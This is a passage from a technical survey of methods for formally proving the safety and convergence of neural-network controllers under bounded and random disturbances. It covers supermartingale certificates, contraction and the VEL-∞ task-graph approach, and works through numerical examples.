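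The shield prevented every unsafe run. Even on the oscillator, it overrode fewer than 2% of the network's actions, although about a quarter of those overrides were unnecessary. The shielded network also settled faster than the program in every case.

### Checking the network and the physics separately

Other researchers verify the network itself. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from a proposed invariant and check the step condition, which involves both the network and its environment. SMT solvers can represent the environment but don't scale to large networks. Network verifiers can handle large networks, but many can't represent an environment whose next state is uncertain.

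Zhou and Tripakis split the check in two, using an intermediate condition they call a bridge. A network verifier shows that every state in the invariant, together with the network's action in that state, satisfies the bridge. An SMT solver then shows that the environment moves from any state and action satisfying the bridge to a state in the invariant. Together, the two results prove the step condition.

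The bridge has to link actions to states. Suppose a counter should go 0, 1, 2, 3 and then back to 0, and the network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. A bridge that only lists the outputs −1 and 1 permits −1 at state 3, which would take the counter to 4. Interval arithmetic failed on the one-number system for the same reason.

To construct a bridge automatically, the algorithm divides the invariant into pieces and bounds the network's outputs on each piece. If the SMT solver can't complete the proof for a piece, the algorithm checks whether every state in the piece leaves the invariant, which would show that the proposed set is not inductive. If this check is inconclusive, the algorithm divides the piece further. In an unbounded state space this process might never stop, though it always did in the experiments.

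The split check is much faster than giving the whole condition to an SMT solver. In slides on the same work, Zhou and Tripakis report timings for nine networks that steer a point around a plane, where the distance moved at each step can vary by a factor of two. The split check took at most 5.2 seconds per network, including one with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Giving the solver the whole condition took between 40 seconds and 50 minutes on the three smallest networks and exceeded the one-hour limit on the other six. Someone must still supply the invariant, and Zhou and Tripakis leave finding it to future work.

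### Learning the policy and certificate together

Mandal and colleagues trained the certificate along with the policy and checked both with a verifier called Marabou. Their spacecraft must dock under a distance-dependent speed limit, like the one in ARCH-COMP. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning with networks of several sizes. Almost all learned to dock, but safety varied erratically with size. Policies with two layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons stayed within the speed limit in 30%, 5% and 100% of test runs, respectively.

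For verification, they used a policy with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. They made five attempts, each limited to 12 hours, on each of five square starting regions, the smallest spanning −1 to 1 on each axis and the largest −5 to 5. A plain neural certificate succeeded only once, on the smallest region. They then fixed the certificate's value in advance on the target and unsafe states, which leaves the network less to learn and the verifier less to check. This extended the method to the region from −3 to 3, but not to the larger ones.

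Chaining certificates removed this limit. The first policy and certificate cover a small region around the target. The second pair only needs to bring the spacecraft into the region that the first pair has proved safe, and each later pair extends the coverage outward in the same way. A chain of five covered starting positions from −11 to 11 and took a little over 5.7 hours to train and verify.

Yang and colleagues reduced the computation in the loop by running the sound verifier only after training. During training, they searched for violations by following gradients, which is fast on a graphics processor but can miss some. The verifier combines linear bounds with splitting, as in reachability analysis. It took 217 seconds to check a model of a small aircraft, compared with 1,935 seconds for an earlier mixed-integer method. On a simple pendulum, the earlier method was slightly faster.

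Requiring V to shrink only below ρ was essential for a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. When Yang and colleagues required V to shrink throughout the box, the gradient search always found violations. With the weaker condition, verification succeeded in 1.1 hours. They also certified a quadrotor that receives only six distance readings from a laser sensor. This required a second network to estimate the state, and the estimation errors became extra variables, bringing the total to eight. Verification took 8.9 hours. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the initial state but not later disturbances. Yang and colleagues name the number of variables as the main remaining obstacle.

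Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that training the policy and certificate networks from random starting values often fails. They first train the policy to imitate a standard controller for the linearised system, then fit the certificate to that policy, and finally train the two together. After a successful proof, they extend it outward in rings without retraining, since the true region of attraction may be larger than the training region.

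### Comparing runs with each other

Contraction proves convergence by showing that any two runs get closer to each other, rather than by measuring the distance to a fixed equilibrium. In the one-number system, two runs with the same disturbances satisfy x' − y' = 0.5(x − y), so the gap halves at every step even though neither run settles down. This is useful for a drone that has to follow a moving reference. If the reference is itself a possible run, the drone converges to it.

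In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a policy together with a distance measure that can vary from state to state. Under this measure, the gap between trajectories shrinks if a certain matrix satisfies an inequality at every state. They use bound propagation to enclose each entry of the matrix in an interval over a whole region, then check matrices whose entries are all at endpoints of their intervals. A quadrotor with ten state variables has more than 10³⁰ such matrices, but a result from linear algebra means they need to check only 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

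How the matrix is written also matters, because bound propagation treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. In a one-variable example, the value must never be positive. The standard formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which fails, while an equivalent formula with fewer repetitions gives a range from −5 to 0, which passes.

Training for the quadrotor took 644 seconds. The bounds are part of the training loss, so a loss of zero is a proof. However, the certified region is not an invariant, so the proof applies only to runs that start close enough to the reference for a tube around the reference to fit inside the region. In simulations started from all over the region, some runs left it and came back, and the proof does not cover those runs. The method also places no limit on the control inputs, although real motors have one.

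### Systems with many parts

A platoon of 300 vehicles, each with a position and a speed, has 600 state variables, far too many for a single certificate. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each vehicle its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which can rise temporarily because of its neighbours. Suppose V₁ falls at a rate of at least V₁, and V₂ changes at a rate of at most 0.5V₁ − V₂. V₂ may grow while V₁ is large, but the sum V₁ + V₂ always falls at a rate of at least half its value, so both go to zero. For more vehicles, the coefficients in these bounds form a matrix, and every Vᵢ goes to zero if the off-diagonal entries are not negative and every eigenvalue has a negative real part. A separate barrier function for each vehicle is used to prevent collisions.

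Reinforcement learning produced the initial controllers, and a counterexample loop adjusted them. In simulation, the certified controllers tracked the desired speed about 12% less accurately than the originals and had a slightly longer average time to collision. Training and verification took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and timed out for 30. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle controllers and certificates for platoons of 30 and 300, without further training or verification.

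The theorem for this reuse does not cover a larger platoon. It requires mapping each vehicle in the new system to a distinct vehicle in the certified one, which is impossible when the new system has more vehicles. Reuse on 300 vehicles therefore also requires showing that the larger matrix still has the right eigenvalues. This is simple if each vehicle's inequality involves only that vehicle and the one ahead, because the matrix is then triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are negative however long the platoon is.

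## What can be proved when disturbances are random?

So far, a proof has had to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set W. Many models instead give the disturbance a probability distribution, and the worst case can then rule out any such proof. The one-number system x' = 0.5x + w from earlier has starting states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 1.5. If w now follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, it has no upper limit, so the next disturbance could carry the system past 1.5 from any state. No set that excludes the unsafe states is therefore inductive, and the system is certain to become unsafe eventually, though this would take roughly 10³⁸ steps on average. A proof can still show that the system very probably reaches its target before it becomes unsafe.

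### Certificates that fall on average

A random disturbance sometimes raises the certificate V, so the proof requires only that, from each state, the expected value of V at the next step be lower than its present value. This makes V a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money at a casino is another example, because any one bet may increase it, but on average each bet lowers it or leaves it the same.

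This limits how often the quantity can reach a high value. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, cannot borrow, and plays a game in which no bet is in her favour until she has either nothing or $100. She can finish with $100 at most 1% of the time. If she did so more often, she would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in such a game.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, built a certificate on this argument. To prove that a run reaches the target G without touching the unsafe set U with probability at least ρ, they look for a continuous function V and a number ε > 0 such that:

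1. V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
2. V(s) ≤ 1 for every starting state s.
3. V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) for every unsafe state s.
4. If s is outside G and V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of V(s') is at most V(s) − ε.

For ρ = 0.99, the level in the third condition is 100, as in the gambler's case.

The proof tracks V along a run until the run enters G or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ). One of these happens with probability 1, because V is never negative and so cannot keep decreasing by ε per step on average forever. By a classical inequality, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level, which here is at most 1 − ρ. So with probability at least ρ, the run enters G before V reaches 1/(1 − ρ), the level of the unsafe states. The method cannot prove ρ = 1 when there are unsafe states, because that level would be infinite.

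In the one-number system, with G defined as |x| ≤ 0.3, the function V = x² has an expected next value of 0.25x² + 0.01, so outside G it falls by at least 0.0575 on average. V is at most 1 on the starting states and at least 2.25 on the unsafe ones, so the success probability is at least 1 − 1/2.25, or about 0.56. The function x¹⁰ also falls on average outside G and is at least 57.7 on the unsafe states, which raises the bound to 0.98. But x¹² fails because its expected value rises near |x| = 0.3. The true probability is much closer to 1 than either bound, since even from x = 1, reaching 1.5 in one step would take a disturbance of ten standard deviations.

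### Checking every state with a grid

The fourth condition covers a continuum of states, and V and the policy are both neural networks. Žikelić and colleagues check the condition on a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and use Lipschitz constants to bound the changes between points. If L_V, L_f and L_π are the constants of V, the dynamics and the policy, moving the state by τ changes V(s) by at most L_V τ. It changes the action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. If the expected fall in V at a grid point exceeds the sum of the two bounds on changes in V, then V also falls on average at every state within τ of that point.

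For example, if all three constants are 2, the sum is 14τ. With τ = 0.01, V must fall by more than 0.14 at each grid point. Larger constants need a finer grid, so the training loss penalises them. To bound the expected value of V, the verifier cuts the range of disturbances into cells, finds an upper bound on V for each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities.

The method first trains an ordinary PPO policy, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. A counterexample loop then adjusts the policy and V together. In 2022 this was the first method to give such guarantees over unlimited time for general Lipschitz systems. Within three hours per run, it proved success probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. The closest earlier method certified only arrival at the target.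 When Žikelić and colleagues derived safety bounds from its certificates, they got 83.4% for the first task, 47.9% for the second and no bound for the third.

Starting from badly trained policies, the method could not certify any of the three while it kept the policy fixed. When it could also change the policy, it reached 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum.

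### Multiplying probabilities along a task graph

A longer task may need several policies in a row. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues describe such a task as a graph whose vertices are regions of the state space and whose edges are reach-avoid subtasks. For each edge, they train a policy with its own certificate and use binary search to find the highest probability of success they can prove. The certificate holds from every state in the region where the edge begins, wherever the previous policy finished in it. The probability of completing a whole path is therefore at least the product of the probabilities proved for its edges.

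They tested the method on a maze of nine rooms with random noise in every move. A single policy trained to go from the bottom-left room to the top-right one sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier could not prove anything about it. With the graph, they certified nine edges, with bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best path used three policies with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%. None of the runs they plotted along this path touched a wall, so the proof, rather than the policies, probably accounts for much of the gap between 33% and 100%.

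Since every extra edge lowers the product, they also derived a stronger bound from the same kind of certificate, using the time V takes to rise. In the maze, one step moves the point by at most 0.1. If V changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it can rise by at most 0.5 per step, so going from 1 to 100 takes at least 198 steps. If V also shrinks by 1% per step on average, its expected value falls by a factor of about seven over 198 steps. The bound on the failure probability falls by the same factor, from 1% to less than 0.14%.

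### Higher probabilities and harder systems

Proving a high probability requires a steep certificate. If the starting and unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, V must rise by at least 99 over that distance for ρ = 0.99, and by 999,999 for ρ = 0.999999. The grid has to become finer in proportion. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise by only 4.6 and 13.8 in these two cases.

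The decrease condition becomes ln E[exp V(s')] ≤ V(s) − ε, where E is the expected value. This is stricter than requiring V to fall on average, because the exponential gives extra weight to disturbances that lead to high values of V. The gentler slope more than makes up for this by allowing a coarser grid. In one example with ρ = 0.9999, the grid can be over 60 times coarser along each axis, so a two-dimensional grid needs over 3,600 times fewer points.

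Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together the largest amplifications of the layers, even if no single input receives the largest amplification in every layer. For a small example network, the usual method gives 10 and theirs gives 4, the exact value. With both improvements, they verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) covers continuous motion using stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously. It requires the expected rate of change of V to be negative. The method divides the state space into cells and bounds the worst violation of each condition in each cell. The training loss is the sum of these bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold, as in the contraction method. During training, the algorithm splits the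 cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin.

For a standard test system with a fixed controller, Kong and colleagues certified a probability of 0.95 in up to five dimensions. The two-dimensional version took 14 seconds, and the five-dimensional version, which used 342,208 cells, took almost 32 hours. An earlier method ran out of memory at three dimensions, although it was about three times faster on a two-dimensional pendulum. They also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems of two or three dimensions. One of these, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, took about 23 hours.

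In ten dimensions, a check of a million random states replaced the cells and took 94 seconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set of states that a random sample would hit at most 0.013% of the time. The certified probability of 0.999994 applies only if the conditions hold on that set too.

Another way to tighten the bound is to let the certificate depend on time. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate polynomial Rᵢ for each number *i* of remaining steps. Apart from small correction terms, Rᵢ(s) is a lower bound on the probability of success from *s* within *i* steps. Rᵢ must be at most 1 on the target, at most 0 on the unsafe set, and at most the expected value of Rᵢ₋₁(s') elsewhere. The correction terms matter because a polynomial that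 is exactly zero on a whole region is zero everywhere. Even with a single polynomial for all times, including these terms raised the proved probability for a one-dimensional system from 0.17 to 0.96.

For a three-dimensional aircraft model, a single polynomial of degree 20 gave no useful lower bound on the probability of reaching the target, while one of degree 24 gave a bound of 0.90 in seven minutes. Using a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each number of remaining steps gave a bound of 0.99 on the probability of reaching the target within 30 steps, in 19 minutes. The 0.99 bound also holds without a time limit, because allowing more time cannot lower the probability of reaching the target. These experiments used linear controllers, not neural networks.

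The single-polynomial conditions, however, do not require strict progress, so a system that never moves could satisfy them without reaching its target. In the experiments, noise rules this out because it eventually pushes every run out of any bounded region.

### Why a bound per cycle runs out

Multiplying probabilities gives a useful bound for a path that ends, but not for a circuit that a policy must repeat forever. If a certificate proves that each cycle succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state where a cycle can begin, the lower bound on the probability of success is 0.99² ≈ 0.98 for two cycles and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100 cycles, and it approaches zero as the number of cycles grows.

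| Proved probability per cycle | Required level of V on unsafe states | Bound after 100 cycles | Bound after 10,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Better certificates keep the bound useful for more cycles, but the bound for the endless task is still zero if the guaranteed probability of staying safe in each cycle is a fixed number below 1. Keeping the bound at 0.99 for a million cycles requires a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per cycle, which means the certificate needs a level of 100 million on the unsafe states.

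A bound of zero does not mean that the policy will fail, because the true success probability per cycle may be 1. If cycles can fail, the product stays above zero only if their failure probabilities shrink fast enough. For instance, if the first cycle fails with probability 1% and each later cycle is half as likely to fail as the one before, all cycles succeed with probability at least 98%. A certificate that gives the same bound for every cycle cannot show this. A proof that covers every disturbance in a bounded set avoids the problem because it guarantees that each cycle succeeds.

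### Streett supermartingales

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) shows how to prove endless behavior directly, without going cycle by cycle. Its method handles requirements given by two sets of states, A and B, known as a Streett pair. A run satisfies the pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. If A contains every state, the run must keep returning to B.

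Their certificate, a Streett supermartingale, is a function V that is never negative and changes as follows:

- In states of A outside B, V falls by at least ε on average.
- In states of B, V may rise on average, but by no more than a fixed amount M.
- In all other states, V does not rise on average.

V is never negative. On average, it falls by at least ε on each visit to A outside B, and it can rise only on visits to B. If a run kept visiting A but stopped visiting B, these decreases would eventually push V below zero, so with probability 1 this does not happen. The formal proof uses a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund.

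The function V = x² from the one-number system is such a certificate. Let A be all states and B the target |x| ≤ 0.3. On average, V falls by at least 0.0575 outside B and rises by at most 0.01 inside it. The state therefore returns to the target infinitely often with probability 1, even with normally distributed noise. The argument does not rely on a per-cycle probability that would compound over repeated returns.

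That noise eventually makes the system unsafe, so no certificate can prove that the system both returns forever and stays safe forever. If the noise instead has mean zero and never exceeds 0.1 in size, the set |x| ≤ 1 is inductive, and V = x² on this set proves both properties. Abate and colleagues call an inductive set used this way a supporting invariant. The certificate has to satisfy its conditions only on that set, which excludes states that the system never reaches but from which the requirement would fail.

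For a task with several stages, an automaton records which stage the run has reached, and the certificate depends on both the system's state and the automaton's. Some requirements need several Streett pairs, each with its own certificate. Abate and colleagues find the policy, invariant and certificates in a single call to a solver, using polynomial or piecewise linear functions instead of neural networks.

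*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) points out that older certificates for visiting a set infinitely often are a special case of Streett supermartingales. A Streett supermartingale exists only if the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite. A walker who steps left or right with equal chance on an endless line returns to the start infinitely often with probability 1, but the expected time to return is infinite, so no Streett supermartingale can prove that the walker keeps returning.

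### Value functions as certificates

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, May 2026) connects these certificates to reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount γ below 1. The paper considers a policy that keeps returning to a set B and receives a reward of 1 at each step spent there, so the value can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). It proves that 1/(1 − γ) minus the value is a Streett supermartingale, provided that a single upper limit on the expected time to reach B holds for all states in a supporting invariant.

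This is because the value rises as the next reward gets closer. The paper's example is x' = 0.5x + w, starting from x = 100 with *w* spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The state reaches the region |x| ≤ 1 within seven steps and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, the value is 10 inside the region, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away, so the certificate is 0, 1 and 1.9. Seven steps away, the certificate is about 5.2, and the next step lowers it by 0.9⁶, or 0.53.

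For general Streett pairs, this reward must also cover states from which the run will never visit A or B again, and these are usually hard to identify. A second design avoids this by rewarding visits to B and penalising visits to A outside B, discounting only at those visits. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty. For example, it must be at least 8.4 times the penalty when γ = 0.99 and the expected number of visits to A before B is at most seven.

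Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid in which a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not, and computed the value functions exactly. The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and for none of the other eight, and an independent model checker gave the same results.

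A continuous system would need a neural network to approximate the value function, which Abate and colleagues have not yet tested. Approximation errors could violate the certificate's inequalities even if the policy is correct, but they could not lead to a false proof because the verifier would reject the certificate. The supporting invariant must still come from another method. The result also covers only policies that succeed with probability 1, although other certificates from 2025 give lower bounds on the probability of success for the same class of endless tasks.

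## How can an endless task be split into short proofs?

If disturbances stay within known bounds, a verifier can sometimes prove that one cycle of a repeating task always succeeds, which leaves no failure probability to accumulate. If every run also ends in a state from which the cycle can start, the same proof covers every later cycle. Wang and Zhu presented a method based on this idea, VEL-∞, at the 2025 Conference on Computer Aided Verification. It splits an endless task into short legs, trains and verifies a policy for each, and joins the policies into a loop.

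Each part of the task must end in a state from which the next part can succeed. In one of Wang and Zhu's examples, a version of Mountain Car, the car must drive back and forth across a valley forever. The return policy may not be able to turn the car round if it arrives at the far side too fast, so the return leg has a precondition that limits the car's speed as well as its position. The outward leg must provably end within those limits. The outward leg has its own precondition, which the car must provably meet at the end of the return leg.

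### A shuttle between two points

A system with a one-number state can show how the proof works. Let x' = x + u + w, where x is the current state, x' is the next state, u is the action, and w is a disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.02. Region A contains the states within 0.1 of 0, and region B contains the states within 0.1 of 1. The task is to go from A to B and back, forever. At each step the policy's action covers half the remaining distance to the target, so u = 0.5(1 − x) on the way to B and u = −0.5x on the way back.

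On the outward leg, each step halves the distance to 1, and the disturbance adds at most 0.02. A run that starts in A is at most 1.1 away from 1, which gives these bounds:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from 1 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.305 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.073 |

After five steps, every run is in B. The return leg mirrors the first, so five more steps bring every run back to A. Every later lap then starts from a state that the calculation already covers, so ten steps of arithmetic are enough to prove that the shuttle runs forever.

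The proof fails with four steps per leg. A run that starts at −0.1 and meets w = −0.02 at every step ends the leg at 0.894, just outside B, where the proof for the return leg does not apply. Allowing more steps fixes this, but it would not help if the disturbance could be as large as 0.05, because the bound on the distance would then approach 0.1 from above without ever reaching it.

Choosing smaller regions removes the four-step failure. Let A be the states from 0 to 0.1 and B the states from 0.9 to 1. The distance to 1 is now at most 1 at the start. Four halvings reduce it to at most 0.0625, and the disturbances add at most 0.0375, so every run ends at 0.9 or above. No run ends above 0.981, so they all end in B, and the return leg is again a mirror image. A smaller region is harder to reach but easier to start from, and here the second effect is larger.

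The controller also needs memory. At *x* = 0.5 it should move right on one leg and left on the other, so *x* alone does not determine the action. VEL-∞ stores the number of the current leg and updates this number when the leg is complete.

### Writing the task down

VEL-∞ starts from a formal description of the task. The language extends Spectrl, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* so that users could state a task without designing a reward function by hand. For example, a user might want a quadcopter to fly to one location and then return to another, while avoiding a building and keeping some fuel in reserve. Spectrl has four operators, and Wang and Zhu add the last one in this list:

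- **achieve φ**: the run eventually reaches a state where the condition φ holds.
- **ψ ensure φ**: the run completes the task ψ, and φ holds throughout.
- **ψ₁; ψ₂**: the run completes ψ₁ and then ψ₂.
- **ψ₁ or ψ₂**: the run completes at least one of the two tasks.
- **repeat ψ**: the run completes ψ again and again without end.

Each condition φ combines linear inequalities on the state variables using "and" and "or", so it describes one or more regions with flat sides. A repeat never finishes, so nothing can follow it in a sequence. One repeat also cannot contain another.

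Wang and Zhu's main example is the nine-room task mentioned earlier, in which a point visits one room and then circles through four others forever. The point starts near the centre of room (1,1) and can move itself at most 0.1 per step in each direction, with a small random disturbance added. Each room is one unit wide. The specification is

(Room₁,₂; repeat(Room₃,₂; Room₃,₃; Room₂,₃; Room₂,₂)) ensure OutsideWall,

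where each room name is short for "achieve the centre of this room".

These operators express part of linear temporal logic, or LTL, a standard language for properties of endless runs. In LTL, Fφ means φ holds now or later, Gφ means φ holds from now on, and Xφ means φ holds at the next step. Visiting φ₁ and then φ₂ is written as F(φ₁ ∧ XFφ₂), staying within φ₃ as Gφ₃, and repeating the two visits forever as GF(φ₁ ∧ XFφ₂).

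Applying the repeat operator to a sequence of visits requires only that the run visit each region infinitely often, in any order, because "achieve" allows any detour that "ensure" does not forbid. A point that circled the four rooms in the opposite direction would also satisfy the nine-room specification, though it would need three laps to visit them once in the listed order. VEL-∞'s controllers still follow the listed order because the algorithm builds them leg by leg.

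Wang and Zhu's language has no conditionals, so it can't express a rule such as "whenever the battery runs low, go to the charger". Streett supermartingales can handle such rules. The restriction allows every task in the language to be translated directly into a graph of reach-avoid tasks.

### From a specification to a task graph

The translation builds on DiRL, an algorithm from Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. Its task graphs have regions as vertices and legs of the task as edges, like the graphs in the previous section. The region where an edge begins is the leg's precondition, the region where it ends is the postcondition, and a label on the edge gives the safety constraint. The nine-room graph takes five steps to build:

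1. Each "achieve" produces a start vertex, a vertex for the room, and an edge from one to the other.
2. To put two tasks in sequence, the algorithm connects the final vertex of the first graph to whatever follows the start vertex of the second, then deletes that start vertex. The four rooms inside the repeat become start → (3,2) → (3,3) → (2,3) → (2,2).
3. The repeat adds an edge from (2,2) back to (3,2), the vertex after the start, and makes (3,2) the new final vertex.
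4. Another sequencing step puts room (1,2) in front, so the graph begins start → (1,2) → (3,2).
5. The "ensure" adds the wall constraint to all six edges.

An "or" would merge the start vertices of two graphs, leaving the search to decide which branch to take.

DiRL and the method of Žikelić and colleagues, which multiplies probabilities along a path, both use graphs without cycles, so they handle only finite tasks. Wang and Zhu allow cycles. A solution to an endless task is then a path made of a prefix that the controller follows once and a cycle that it repeats forever. In the nine-room graph, the prefix has two edges and the cycle has four.

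### What the verifier proves for each edge

Suppose an edge leads from region P to region Q. The verifier uses Flow* to compute the reachable sets from P for the next H steps. It encloses each set in a box and checks two conditions:

- Every state in the boxes for steps 0 to H − 1 satisfies the edge's safety constraint.
- The box for step H lies entirely inside Q.

The next leg begins at step H, so its check covers the safety of that step. Wang and Zhu estimate H from test episodes and train each policy to pass both checks. Each computation covers only one leg, so approximation errors have much less time to grow than over a whole lap or many laps.

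After verifying an edge, the algorithm usually replaces Q with the final box, which lies inside Q and may be much smaller. The policy for the next leg then has to work from fewer starting states. In the shuttle with five steps per leg, B shrinks from [0.9, 1.1] to [0.927, 1.011]. From there, the return leg ends in [−0.010, 0.070], well inside A.

The controller runs each policy until the state enters the target region, then switches to the next policy. A run that arrives before step H can switch early, because the next proof covers every state in the region. Once the region has been shrunk, the controller has to use the smaller region to decide when to switch. For example, a shuttle run can be at 0.91 after four steps, which is inside the original B but outside the set from which the verifier proved the return leg.

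### Why the cycle can run forever

Wang and Zhu's soundness theorem applies to a path whose edges have all passed the check. The theorem states that every run of the joined controller satisfies the task graph, and the proof is an induction over the legs:

1. The run begins in the start region, which is the precondition of the first leg.
2. If a leg begins inside its precondition, the edge proof guarantees that the run stays safe and reaches the postcondition within H steps.
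3. That postcondition is the precondition of the next leg, so step 2 applies again.
4. The last leg of the cycle ends in the region where the cycle began, so there is always a next leg.

The run therefore returns to this region infinitely often. The region R is an inductive invariant for the whole cycle, meaning that C(R), a set containing every state in which a cycle from R can end, lies inside R. In the nine-room example, Wang and Zhu's plot shows the last box of the cycle inside the box in room (3,2) where the cycle started. Approximation error can't build up from one cycle to the next, because the edge proofs cover every state in which the next cycle can begin.

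A separate theorem shows that a run satisfies the graph exactly when it satisfies the original specification. As printed, the definition behind this theorem has a small error. It orders the times at which the run visits each vertex as i₀ ≤ i₁ ≤ i₂ ≤ ..., which allows consecutive visits to happen at the same time. For example, suppose the task is "repeat achieve φ" and a run enters φ at step 5, leaves, and never returns. The sequence 0, 5, 5, 5, ... meets the definition, so the run satisfies the graph but not the specification. Jothimurugan and colleagues avoid this in DiRL by requiring each visit after the first leg to come strictly later than the one before. The error doesn't affect a controller whose legs each take at least one step.

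### Choosing the cheapest cycle

A task graph may offer several ways to complete the task. For example, in a 16-room version, the specification lets the controller choose between two circuits. To compare them, the algorithm needs a weight for each edge.

DiRL estimates the probability *p* that an edge's policy succeeds and uses −log *p* as the edge's weight. Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. On an endless cycle, any fixed chance of failure per lap would make the total weight infinite. VEL-∞ accepts only policies that succeed under every permitted disturbance, so it can use the number of steps H as the weight instead.

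VEL-∞ compares whole paths by the length of their cycles first, and by the length of their prefixes only if the cycles are equally long. It would prefer a 10-step cycle with a 500-step prefix to an 11-step cycle with a 5-step prefix. The first plan takes more steps in total until lap 495, when the totals are equal, and fewer after that. In an endless task, the plan with the shorter cycle eventually takes fewer steps in total, however long its prefix is.

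The search is based on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by always continuing from the unprocessed vertex with the lowest-weight path from the start. VEL-∞ trains and verifies policies for a vertex's outgoing edges only when it processes that vertex, so it may never train policies for more distant parts of the graph. When the search reaches a final vertex with outgoing edges, a second search looks for a low-weight cycle through that vertex. The algorithm repeats this for each final vertex and keeps the result with the lowest weight.

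The printed algorithm does not always find the shortest path, because it stops as soon as any edge reaches the final vertex. Suppose the start leads to P in 1 step and to Q in 2, and the final vertex is 100 steps from P and 3 steps from Q. The search processes P first and returns a path of 101 steps, although the path through Q takes 5. Dijkstra's algorithm stops only when the final vertex is the closest to the start of those left to process, and DiRL does the same.

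Even this would not guarantee the shortest path, because the edge weights depend on the states from which each policy starts, and these depend on the route taken so far. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore describe Dijkstra's order as a heuristic in their setting. A poor choice makes the lap or prefix longer than necessary, but it does not make the proof wrong.

### A gap when two edges enter the same region

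But shrinking a region can leave a gap in the proof. The soundness theorem requires every edge on the path to end inside the region from which the verifier proved the next edge. The algorithm as printed doesn't always ensure this when two edges lead into the same vertex.

Consider the task "achieve S₁ or S₂, then S₃, then S₄", with the same dynamics and disturbances as the shuttle. S₁ contains the states within 0.1 of 0, S₂ those within 0.1 of 2, and S₃ those within 0.1 of 1. Suppose the search has found a way to reach S₁ in 5 steps and S₂ in 8. It then proceeds as follows:

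1. It processes S₁ and trains a policy for the edge to S₃. If this is the shuttle's halving policy, the edge takes 5 steps and ends between 0.927 and 1.011. The algorithm shrinks S₃ to this interval and records a route of 10 steps.
2. It processes S₂, because 8 is less than 10, and trains a policy to reach the smaller S₃. A policy that covers three quarters of the distance to 0.97 at each step takes 4 steps and ends between 0.947 and 1.001. The algorithm shrinks S₃ again and records a route of 12 steps.
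3. It processes S₃ and trains the edge to S₄, starting only from states between 0.947 and 1.001.
4. It uses the cheaper route to S₃, which goes through S₁.

A run on this route can enter S₃ at 0.93, where the proof for the edge to S₄ does not apply. The algorithm verified the edge from S₁ when S₃ was larger and does not recheck it after S₃ shrinks. The controller might still work from 0.93, but the proof no longer covers the whole path. An endless task with an "or" in the middle of its cycle can have the same problem, and the controller would then pass through the unproved connection in every cycle.

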